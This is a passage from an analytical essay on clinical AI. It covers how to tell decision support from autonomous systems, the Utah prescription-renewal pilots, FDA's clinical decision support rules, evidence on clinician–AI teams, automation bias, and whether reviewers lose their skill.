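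The third question identifies a doctor who never looks only if we ask it about many cases. In any single case, a doctor with a veto passes. The radiologist would have cancelled the biopsy if she had become convinced that the spot was a scar, and that is true even if she never forms a view of her own. We can instead have her write down her own answer before she sees the software's, and then record her final decision. When the two answers match, we can't tell which one determined the decision. Among the remaining cases, let k be the share in which her final decision follows the software. If she and the software disagree on 20 scans in 100 and she ends up following it on 18 of them, k is 0.9, and the software is settling nearly all of their disagreements.

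The value of k measures only where the influence on the decision lies, so a high k is not a criticism of her. She may follow the software because it is usually right or because she is tired, and k is the same either way.

### Scores, queues and unread scans

A risk score is the least autonomous case. A program estimates that a patient has a 12% chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years, and a family doctor considers whether to prescribe a statin. She signs the prescription, she can decline to, and if she thinks about each patient, her change of mind matters. But if her clinic tells its doctors to prescribe whenever the score is above 10%, her views matter less than those of whoever wrote the rule, who could alter thousands of prescriptions by setting the threshold at 15% instead. By the third test, then, the person making the decision can be someone who has never met the patient.

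Triage software sets the order in which a doctor examines patients, but she still examines every one. If it places a patient with a slow bleed in the brain near the bottom of the list, his position may matter more than anything the doctor does when she reaches him. A nurse may be allowed to move him up, but she would need a reason to look that far down. If nobody reviews the ranking, the software supports the diagnosis but decides who waits. It makes sense to ask whether the software supports or makes each decision, rather than to call the whole product supportive or autonomous.

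Some proposed scan readers would report normal results without a clinician checking them. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme for chest X-rays in which the AI alone reports those it classes as normal with high confidence, and the rest go through the hospital's usual process. The Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for a product of this kind in 2022.

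For the X-rays that the AI reports alone, its output determines the result, because nobody can change the report before it goes out. Mistakes in these reports are also hard to find. When the software wrongly marks a scar as cancer, a radiologist looks at the image and may correct it. When it wrongly reports a cancer as normal, the hospital finds out only if the patient comes back or someone audits a sample. A narrow program can also miss the problem that prompted the scan. If the lung software looked only for cancer and filed the scan of the man who fell on the stairs as normal, nobody would find his broken rib.

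### Retinal photographs and insulin doses

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the retinal system that the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges mentioned. Staff in an ordinary clinic photograph the retinas of an adult with diabetes, and the software gives one of two results: it has detected more than mild diabetic eye disease and the patient should see an eye specialist, or it has not and the patient should be screened again in 12 months. The authorisation was based on a study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites, in which the software correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it.

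The family doctor can still refer a patient who complains of blurred vision, whatever the software reports. But most family doctors cannot grade a retinal photograph, so they have no basis for reaching a different diagnosis from the same picture. For them, the system makes the diagnosis, although they can still decide on the referral. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, proposed moving retinal AI to a new payment track for software-based clinical services in 2027.

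UpDoc, a phone app for adults with type 2 diabetes, is harder to classify. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets and the algorithm for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the software computes insulin instructions within those settings. FDA cleared the app on 23 December (FDA, 2025). McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) notes that the company announced the clearance six months later, calling UpDoc the first such medical software to use large language models that talk to patients.

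No clinician looks at Tuesday's dose, so it is unclear who decides on it. It might be the patient, since he could refuse to inject it, but he may not know enough to judge the dose. Doctors have long given patients written instructions such as "add two units every three days until your morning reading is below the target", and nobody thinks the piece of paper makes the decision. If UpDoc only carries out a rule that a clinician has chosen, she decided on the dose when she chose the rule.

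That defence works only to the extent that she chose the settings herself. The FDA approved in advance a list of changes the company may make, including changes to the default glucose range, the number of readings the software averages and the highest dose a clinician can set. A clinician who leaves the defaults alone has let the company choose for her. The approved plan also requires the dosing logic to stay deterministic, so identical readings always produce identical instructions. This limits how much the language model can affect a dose, but the logic still gives a wrong answer if the conversation software records 210 when the patient said 110.

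The summary for UpDoc lists clinical studies as "not applicable". FDA relied on UpDoc's similarity to an earlier insulin system, tests of the software, and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use it safely. For SmartAdjust, Insulet's technology for automating insulin dosing in type 2 diabetes, FDA reviewed a study in which 289 adults used it for 13 weeks.

### Prescription renewal in Utah

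Doctronic's system handles requests to renew prescriptions for drugs patients already take. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label or bottle, and the software checks a national record of dispensed prescriptions. It then asks about side effects and changes in health, and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It covers about 190 drugs and is not allowed to start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

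By the definitions used here, Utah has authorised an autonomous system for renewing prescriptions but has so far been running decision support. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported a plan for doctors to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the system would handle that class alone. In the first phase, a doctor must approve every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, and in October *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Origo, described the pilot as still in that phase. News reports in January 2026 had described renewals without any doctor.

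TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports figures from the first five months that give some idea of what the doctors contribute. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. They thought 31% of the escalations were overcautious. By these figures, the doctor and the AI differed in about 15 of every 100 requests, so the doctors were not approving everything they saw.

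This still does not measure k, because the published figures do not include what the doctors would have done without the AI's recommendation. The doctors also judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the doctor might never learn of it.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the dispensing record with a patient's full health record, which may show failing kidneys or a new pregnancy. It recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share the full record or see a doctor by video, but does not recommend requiring either. A doctor who sees only the dispensing record has the authority to refuse a renewal but may lack the information that would lead her to refuse.

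People involved in the pilot disagree about who exercises judgement in it. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that there are doctors in the loop "but the AI is still doing all the work". The state similarly argues in its memorandum that Doctronic is in practice exercising clinical judgement, even with a doctor reviewing each case, and should therefore drop the clause in its terms of service that disclaims malpractice. The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which asked the state to suspend the pilot in April 2026, objected that renewing a prescription is itself a clinical decision, because someone has to reassess the patient.

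### Where US law draws its line

American law has its own way of separating advice from something more. An act of Congress from 2016 exempts some software from regulation as a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on 29 January, explains how the agency reads the exemption. Software must meet all four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
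2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by describing in plain language the software's inputs, its general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The software should also point out missing or unexpected information about the patient. FDA does not accept that software for urgent decisions can meet this condition, because a hurried clinician is unlikely to have time for the review and is more prone to automation bias. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical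 Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that FDA has not defined "urgent".

Two of FDA's examples show the effect of time pressure. One program estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, and FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against it. If the same program predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours, FDA regulates it as a device. The same doctor signs in both cases, with the same formal authority, but she has less time to think in the second.

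The legal line is closest to the second test, since both depend on whether the clinician has the information and time to decide otherwise. But the FDA looks at what the developer intends and provides, not at what happens in the clinic. The software is still exempt if a doctor never opens the explanation and accepts every score. The explanation may also be fairly general, describing how the developer built and tested the model without letting the doctor check why it gave this patient a score of 12%.

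The first condition matches none of the three tests. The radiologist's lung software is a device because it analyses images, no matter how carefully she reads each scan or how often she overrules it. Software that gives recommendations to patients is also a device, whether or not the patients think them over. The FDA is sorting products by how much oversight they need, and a product can be a device without making any decisions.

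Doctronic fits the scheme badly because a renewal sent to a pharmacist looks more like an instruction than advice for a professional to weigh, so the exemption would be hard to claim. Yet FDA told reporters in January that the pilot was outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that by July FDA had signalled that it did not plan to intervene. American states license the people who practise medicine and FDA regulates the products they use, so software that seems to be practising medicine could fall under either.

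### Dividing the cases

Any arrangement in which a clinician checks each output rests on the assumption that the clinician and the system should look at the same cases. Several research groups have proposed dividing the cases between them instead, partly because clinicians and AI systems tend to make different kinds of mistakes.

The simplest version, CoDoC, uses the AI's answer when the AI is confident and a clinician's when it is not. Jia and colleagues object that some decisions are too important to leave to the AI, however confident it is. The chest X-ray scheme avoids this problem by letting the AI report only normal results, but it gives clinicians no help with abnormal ones. A third scheme also lets the AI report results it is confident are normal, and clinicians read the rest without seeing its predictions. The system warns them if they miss a lesion that the AI is confident about.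 In one study, dividing cases this way raised sensitivity (the share of diseased patients correctly identified) by 2.6% and specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly identified) by 1.0%, compared with radiologists working unaided.

Jia and colleagues want three routes for decisions: AI alone, clinician alone, and both together. The AI's confidence should be only one factor in choosing the route, because neural networks are often confident when they are wrong. A hospital should also consider how much depends on the result, what is known about the patient, and where the AI and the clinicians each tend to fail. Their example is a program that reads bowel biopsies, which make up about a tenth of the tissue samples laboratories receive. Between 30% and 40% of these biopsies are normal, so even a perfect program that reported only normal samples would leave pathologists with well over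 half the work.

They call their approach "autonomous decision support", which combines two roles that this section has distinguished, since the system is autonomous on the first route and supports a decision on the third. The name also obscures the decision about which patients' cases reach a human at all. A person with a worrying history should perhaps see a clinician even if the AI classifies the sample as normal with high confidence, but the routing program can arrange this only if it receives the history. By the third test, much of the authority over such a patient belongs to the developers and clinicians who wrote the routing rule.

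### Replacement by degrees

The tests may seem to assume that someone, at some point, chooses between support and autonomy. Critics worry that nobody will. Their argument can be put like this:

1. A clinician's influence can shrink gradually, for instance from studying each case to approving forty at a time.
2. When a system has done well so far, each small reduction in checking looks reasonable.
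3. None of these reductions changes who signs or who formally has the last word.
4. A hospital can therefore end up with a system that makes the decisions, although nobody ever decided that it should.

Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, offer a reason to expect the third step. They distinguish where work is done from where an organisation keeps the evidence, review and sign-off that let it defend the result. AI makes the work easy to move, but responsibility is much harder to transfer, particularly when checking an output takes substantial resources, so sign-off tends to stay where it was. If they are right, sign-off will be among the last things to change, and a regulator who watches only that will be very late to notice that the work has moved.

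Another Utah pilot reduces doctors' review in explicit stages. Nolla Health's app prescribes topical acne treatments after analysing photographs of the patient's face. At first, two doctors review every prescription before it goes out. Later, the AI sends prescriptions straight to the pharmacist and doctors review all of them afterwards. In the final phase, doctors review a sample of at least 10%. To advance between phases, the company must show at least 95% agreement between the AI and the reviewing doctors, and no missed case in which the AI should have stopped and called a doctor. According to Holland & Knight, the prescription record identifies the overseeing prescriber and the AI's role. In the final phase, up to 90% of prescriptions may name a prescriber who has never seen them.

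Announcing the phases answers part of the worry, since the state has to approve each step, but it does not address what may happen within the first phase. Doctors might agree with the AI 95% of the time because it is excellent or because they have stopped looking closely. If reviewers see the AI's choice before making their own, weaker oversight could produce the agreement rate used to justify reducing oversight. Having them write down a prescription before seeing the AI's choice, at least for a sample of patients, would distinguish between the two explanations.

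Defenders of the pilots can reply that medicine without AI already works this way. In a memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy points out that a covering doctor often approves a queue of refill requests with little individual review. Utah pharmacists may also give an emergency refill of many drugs without asking the prescriber. The comparison is fair up to a point, since it shows that prescriptions were being approved with little judgement before AI arrived. But the office also concedes that a pharmacist may know the patient and can talk to them face to face, and that missing information matters most in long-term illness.

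Influence can also shift because the product changes. Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a tool after a health system has accepted it, without the scrutiny it first received. A value of k from the month of installation could then be out of date two years later, because the program would be different and the doctors perhaps less attentive.

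## Whether clinicians and AI decide better together or apart

A radiologist who follows the software in 18 of 20 disagreements has given it most of the influence, but we cannot tell from that figure whether her patients would do better if she followed it in all 20, or in none. People who want a human to have the final say usually assume that human review improves decisions. This is a factual claim, and a proper test needs three arrangements. The system decides some cases alone, clinicians decide others alone, and in the rest the system proposes an answer that clinicians can change. The claim is true only if the reviewed cases have better outcomes than those the system decided alone.

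Most studies leave out one of these arrangements, and some researchers recommend doing so. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the relevant question is whether physicians supported by AI do better than physicians without it. That comparison is sensible for a hospital deciding whether to buy a product, but it can't show whether giving physicians the final decision helps, because a physician makes the final decision in both cases.

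### Doctors and systems on the same cases

On 22 October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a comparison in *Science* between generalist physicians and MAI-DxO, a program that uses a large language model to simulate a panel of doctors. Each case begins with a short description. The doctor or program then asks questions and orders tests step by step, and a second program releases only the findings requested from the case file. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis 83.2% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36.1%, according to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026). Physicians without reference materials were right 22% of the time. On 325 more typical emergency cases, the program was right 80.3% of the time and the physicians 46.8%.

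The physicians worked alone, whereas in practice such hard cases go to specialists or whole teams. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* points out that no specialists took part. It also reports that GPT-5, the underlying general-purpose model, solved 78.9% of the hard cases with only a short prompt, so the simulated panel added about four percentage points.

The emergency cases have other weaknesses. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* explains that they came from admitted patients with a clear complaint and a final diagnosis, which leaves out everyone the emergency department sent home. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the records and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13 (18%). Unless those 71 were unusually doubtful, some answers that the researchers marked wrong, from both the doctors and the program, may have been right. The program holding the file could also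 invent a plausible answer to a question when the file had none.

Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) tested MIRA in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*. MIRA questions a simulated patient, orders tests, diagnoses, prescribes drugs and books operations within a simulated hospital record system. The researchers gave 311 real emergency cases, each with one of eight diagnoses, to MIRA and to two groups of physicians. MIRA was right in 87.8% of cases, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians and 71.1% for a group made up mostly of doctors still in training.

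Part of this gap may come from the set-up. Doctors can normally order a standard panel of blood tests at once. Ferber and colleagues left such panels out to make the task harder, so each measurement had to be chosen from a list of 246. MIRA ordered about 51% of the blood measurements in the real patients' records, and the board-certified physicians ordered about 28%. Working through a long list is tedious for a person but easy for a program. The simulated patient also answered from a doctor's written history, so its answers were probably clearer than those of a frightened person in pain.

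The study may also understate what AI can do, because MIRA was built on a model that was already out of date, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*. The same article describes a test of Google's AMIE, also built on an outdated model, against 21 primary care physicians in 100 cases that ran over several visits, with actors playing the patients by text. Reviewers rated AMIE's plan at the first visit as appropriate in 95% of cases and the physicians' plans in 72%. So the systems' advantage extends beyond diagnosis to planning, at least in text consultations with actors.

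None of these comparisons had a doctor review the program's answers, but the MIRA results give some idea of what a reviewer could achieve. MIRA was wrong in 38 of the 311 cases, and the board-certified physicians were right in 18 of those. They were wrong in 48 of the 273 cases that MIRA got right. The 18 and 48 are inferred from the published significance test, which depends on how many cases only one side got right. No other split fits its result (P = 0.000287). A reviewer who corrected MIRA in exactly those 18 cases would have raised accuracy from 87.8% to 93.6%, while one who always imposed her own answer would have lowered it to 78.1%. The value of review therefore depends on how well doctors can tell the 18 cases they should overrule from the 48 they should leave alone, and researchers can find that out only by having doctors review the answers.

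Defenders of review can reply that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study from April 2026 in which an OpenAI model read an emergency patient's records and correctly suggested that lupus, an autoimmune disease, had inflamed the heart. A doctor who had never thought of lupus could still have checked the idea against the patient's history and ordered a blood test. Doctors might therefore be much better reviewers than their unaided scores indicate. But a fluent wrong answer could also make a doctor overlook the right one.

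### How the teams have done

*Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. The physician Rajiva Gupta reports in Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* that clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but that fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately. Medical Economics also quotes the finding that the teams did not outperform the AI alone. These results are good evidence that AI helps clinicians, but much weaker evidence that adding a clinician improves on the AI's own performance.

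Medical Economics reports that a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, found that pairing people with AI improved results when the people were better at the task, but produced worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better. More recently, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of clinicians using language models. In the studies that tested clinicians alone, clinicians with a model, and the model alone, clinicians with a model did not always do better than the model alone. Wang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

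Both of the larger reviews set a demanding standard because they compare the team with whichever partner scored higher. When the two partners are about equally good, the higher score in a given study is partly luck, which makes the standard slightly too high. The design of the experiments is also disputed. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the studies behind the 106 experiments and attributes the poor average to designs that paid too little attention to human learning. A radiologist who never finds out which of her overrides were mistaken cannot get better at overriding. Many real clinics have the same fault, since a doctor who sends a patient home may never hear what happened next.

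Liu and colleagues found larger gains when clinicians looked at the case and the AI's output at the same time than when they looked at one after the other. Having doctors write down their own answer first is a way to measure the software's influence, but it may make their decisions somewhat less accurate. That is a reason to do it for only a sample of patients.

The best evidence that doctors have something to add comes from a study that combined the answers of several people and several AI models, described in analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. Groups of AI models did better than 85% of the human diagnosticians, but humans often knew the diagnosis when the AI failed, and mixed groups were the most accurate. People and models tend to make different mistakes, so each can make up for some of the other's. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic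 decisions* reports a similar result from *The Lancet Digital Health*, in which physicians' input improved the performance of AI models on complex cases.

These results support keeping doctors involved, but not giving one doctor a veto. In the study of collectives, the researchers collected independent answers and combined them by a fixed rule, so nobody decided whether to accept the AI's answer. A rule that makes good use of doctors' opinions is consistent with Meehl's position. To get this benefit, a hospital would ask the radiologist for her own reading and use a formula to weigh it against the software's score, which would break the physician-in-the-loop rule.

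### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

Automation bias is only one way a reviewer can go wrong. She can also reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

Dratsch and colleagues demonstrated automation bias in an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with the help of what seemed to be an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made 12 of them wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%. Radiologists might check more carefully when a real patient depends on the result, though they would also have more scans waiting.

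The problem also arises in ordinary consultations when doctors use language models. For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), Dreher, Sauer and colleagues interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany, 15 of whom used AI at least several times a week. Most had seen a model produce made-up information. Fourteen stressed that the decision remained theirs, yet three admitted to a case in which an answer had strongly influenced them or nearly had. Several thought that general practitioners are especially exposed because they have no senior colleague nearby to ask.

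Evidence of algorithm aversion is also plentiful. According to epocrates, it appears in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice and is strongest among experts. In a 2023 experiment, Agarwal and colleagues gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions for chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than most of them, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave too much weight to their own opinions. In an older, much-cited experiment, epocrates reports, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnostic reasoning and physicians using it scored 76%, so the physicians must have rejected good answers or failed to ask for them.

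Automation bias and algorithm aversion can affect the same doctor on different cases. She may accept a wrong score on a scan that looks routine and reject a correct one on a scan where she has already formed an opinion. Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, looked for both errors. Three physicians ranked the answers of three AI models to 315 exam-style cases. The researchers counted a wrong answer ranked first as over-reliance and a correct answer ranked low as aversion. They found over-reliance even on the model that showed its searches and calculations as it worked. Their measure probably exaggerates over-reliance, because one answer had to come first even if all three were wrong.

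### When review adds errors

How often these two mistakes happen determines whether review is worth having. Let e be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong. Let c be the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. (This c is different from the one in Meehl's argument about overrides, which was the share of disagreements that the doctor gets right.) After review, the share of cases with an error is

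e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w.

This is lower than e only when

e × c > (1 − e) × w.

The left side is the errors she removes, and the right side is the errors she adds. Rejecting a wrong diagnosis counts as a correction only if her own diagnosis is right, because replacing it with another wrong one still leaves the patient misdiagnosed.

Suppose an AI system is wrong in 5% of 1,000 cases, so it makes 50 errors on its own. If a clinician reviewing its outputs corrects 40% of these errors, 30 remain. But if she also wrongly overturns 3% of the 950 correct outputs, she adds 28 or 29 errors, and the total rises from 50 to about 58.

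The outcome depends heavily on how good the system is. Here is the same reviewer with three systems, again over 1,000 cases:

| System's error rate | Errors without review | Errors removed | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 24 | 144 |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 29.7 | 35.7 |

She corrects as many errors as she introduces when the system is wrong about 7% of the time. She reduces errors overall when the system is worse than that, but more than triples them when it is much better, even though she is no worse at her job. This may be why people helped weak systems and hindered strong ones in the 106 experiments. A hospital also can't rely indefinitely on one study of human review, because software updates change the system's error rate.

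Review looks even worse with the rates from Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. The very experienced radiologists caught about 46% of the software's wrong suggestions and departed from about 18% of the right ones, so the software would have to be wrong more than 28% of the time for their review to reduce errors. For the inexperienced radiologists, it would have to be wrong about half the time. But the task was to choose a grade on a scale, and some of the "errors" were probably between neighbouring grades that would lead to the same treatment. For decisions such as whether to call a woman back, the software is likely to be wrong much less often.

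Asking doctors to be more vigilant is not a simple fix, because a more suspicious reviewer catches more errors but also overturns more correct outputs, so c and w tend to rise together. It helps more if reviewers get better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. That might come from feedback on past overrides or from information the system lacked, such as the ten-year-old scan on which the radiologist finds the same spot. A hospital could also limit review to the kinds of cases where the system is less accurate. If the software is wrong in 5% of cases overall but in 20% of scans from patients with old tuberculosis scars, the reviewer in the table would do harm on average but good in that group.

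The strongest objection to this arithmetic is that it counts all errors equally. In the example, the reviewer removes 20 errors and adds 28.5, so her review is still worthwhile if the errors she removes are on average about one and a half times as harmful as those she adds. That could easily be so if she catches absurd outputs, such as a tenfold overdose, and most of her mistaken overrides lead only to an unnecessary follow-up scan. But the errors she adds could be the more harmful ones if she dismisses correct warnings of cancer because the spots look like scars. To find out, researchers would have to record which errors reviewers catch and what would have happened to the patients, but team studies have mostly reported accuracy.

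### From right answers to healthier patients

A diagnosis helps a patient only if it changes what happens next for the better. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between 2015 and 2025, found that most of them reported benefits for human–AI teams. However, the studies usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

Gupta reports in Hindustan Times that AI improved diagnoses in a 2026 Kenyan trial but did not significantly reduce treatment failure, which broadly means that the patient does not get better on the treatment given. This could be because many people who visit a clinic recover whatever the doctor diagnoses or prescribes, because two different diagnoses can lead to the same prescription, or because some patients can't afford the right drug even when it is prescribed. Treatment failure may also have fallen by too little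 for the trial to detect. The result is a good reason not to treat an improvement in diagnosis as an improvement in health, though it doesn't prove that the AI made no difference to patients. The trial also doesn't show whether clinicians should have the final say, because it tested AI as an aid to them.

The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening has the strongest design. Researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. For half, two radiologists read each scan, as is standard. For the other half, software first scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. On the riskier scans, the radiologists also had the software's marks to help them.

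Gommers and colleagues published the trial's main result in *The Lancet* in January 2026. They counted interval cancers, which come to light between screenings and which screening may have missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The researchers had set out to show that the AI group did no worse, within a margin fixed in advance, and they succeeded. The small difference in the AI group's favour could be chance. Screening found 80.5% of the cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. According to an earlier report from the trial, AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

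Most scans in the AI group were read by one radiologist instead of two, and the women did at least as well. This counts against the idea that more human checking always makes decisions better. But a radiologist still read every scan, so MASAI does not show what would have happened if the software had cleared the low-risk scans on its own. Interval cancers are also not the outcome that matters most. Some of the extra cancers found in the AI group might never have made anyone ill, and it will take years to learn whether fewer women die.

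Researchers are beginning to test the newer systems in trials with real patients. Inc. Russia mentions an October 2026 study in *The Lancet* in which AMIE took part in real urgent-care visits while physicians watched. It also describes Microsoft's plan to run MAI-DxO alongside normal care at a Boston hospital and compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. This comparison can show how often MAI-DxO is wrong about real patients. It can show how well doctors review the program's recommendations only if some of them see those recommendations before deciding.

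### Whether reviewers lose their skill

The review condition treats c as fixed, but using a system may gradually change it. A doctor who has relied on software for years may be less able to notice its mistakes. One of the trainees Dreher and colleagues interviewed said that noticing a mistake required "a certain amount of knowledge". If using the system keeps doctors from acquiring that knowledge or lets it fade, they become worse at checking the system, and the final-say rule depends on their ability to do so.

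The best-known evidence of such deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to highlight possible growths. They compared only examinations done without the AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

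A fall of six percentage points is large, and chance alone would rarely produce it. But the study compared two periods and had no control group of centres without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused it. Venet Osmani, who works on clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 once the AI-assisted ones are included. Busier doctors may have been more tired. The patients may also have differed between the two periods.

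Another figure from the study supports the critics. After AI was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the 28.4% they had found before. This kind of AI has usually raised detection in randomised trials, so if lost skill were the whole explanation, we would expect the AI to make up for much of the loss. Detection with AI was a little better than without it in the same months, but both rates were lower than before, as we would expect if the patients or the workload had changed. The doctors may also have become less attentive, whether or not the AI was on.

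Even if the AI caused the fall, three months seems a short time for an expert to lose an ability. The doctors may have searched less carefully because they had got used to the AI searching for them. A reminder or a few unassisted sessions might reverse that change of habit. A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year or more, then test all of them without it, both before and after a period of unassisted practice.

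The German trainees Dreher and colleagues interviewed worried about deskilling, but the study did not measure anyone's skill. The more serious possibility for trainees may be that they never learn to do without AI what their teachers could. Comparing experienced doctors before and after they start using AI could not detect this.

Doctors can lose a skill without patients being harmed. If a scan finds a problem more reliably than a doctor's hands can, it may not matter much that doctors have become worse at finding it by touch. Deskilling does harm when the system is unavailable, when it is used on a kind of patient it handles badly, or when someone has to review its outputs. Even a modest decline in skill can mean that review adds more errors than it removes. Suppose a system is wrong in 5% of 1,000 cases, and a doctor catches 40% of its errors while overturning 2% of its correct outputs.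 Her review removes 20 errors and adds 19. If she comes to catch only 30% of the errors, her review removes 15 and still adds 19.

Hospitals could try to prevent this by having doctors work without the system on some days, much as airline pilots practise flying by hand. Pilots can do much of this practice in a simulator, and radiologists could practise on old scans. Colonoscopists would mostly have to practise on real patients, and if the AI does help to find growths, they would be more likely to miss one when working without it.

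## Unexplained advice and disagreement between clinician and AI

Clinicians usually have to check a system's output without knowing how the system arrived at it. We need to ask whether the radiologist may act on unexplained advice at all before we ask whether she should believe the software's high cancer score or her own view that the spot is a scar.

### Reasons to give the patient

If she sends the man for a biopsy because of the score, he can fairly ask why. One argument holds that she must have a proper answer:

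1. A clinician may do something risky to a patient only if she can give him her reasons.
2. When she follows a system whose workings nobody can follow, her only reason is that the system produced that output.
3. This is not a reason she can offer him, because neither of them can examine it.
4. She may therefore not act on the output.

The standard in this argument comes from how doctors consult each other. A colleague who thinks the spot is cancer can point to its ragged edge, and the doctor who asked can look at the edge herself. *Ethics of AI in Radiology* (2022) quotes a similar test from the statistician David Spiegelhalter, who asks whether one could explain to an individual how a system reached its conclusion in that person's case. Most current AI systems that read medical images would fail this test.

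The third premise is doubtful. She might tell the man, to use invented figures, that of every 100 spots the program has scored this high at her hospital, 60 turned out to be cancer. He can ask whether those patients were like him and who counted them. So he has something to examine, and the figure is a good reason to think he may have cancer, although it doesn't describe the spot itself.

She can't tell him whether his spot is one of the other 40. A colleague's reasons might help, because she could notice that the colleague had mistaken a blood vessel for part of the spot. Without an explanation, she loses a chance to catch exceptions. How much this matters depends on how common exceptions are and how good she would be at recognising them.

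### Treatments that nobody could explain

The philosopher Alex John London argues that demanding explanations from AI means asking for something medicine often lacks. Doctors gave aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. Evidence that the drugs worked was enough to justify using them. London's view is that accuracy should come before rationales, and that insisting on explanations may delay systems that would help patients (summarised in Mattioli and Pelillo, 2026, in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*).

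London also thinks that relying on explanations has done harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning. The theory sounded convincing, but trials eventually showed it was false. He instead wants developers to test each system on the exact task it is meant for, and regulators to restrict it to that task.

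Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, question the comparison with aspirin. Aspirin works the same way every year, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. They also imagine an algorithm that correctly learns to expect severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. The factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm keeps overestimating the severity of these patients' cancers. Surgeons then remove tumours that would never have caused trouble. Nobody notices the error, because the patients do well afterwards and the surgery appears to have worked.

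Véliz and colleagues conclude that only randomised trials could reveal the overtreatment. That is close to what London wants, so the example mostly shows that a good test result can become outdated. But an explanation could have helped earlier, because anyone who could see that the algorithm relied on postcodes would have known to check it when the factory closed.

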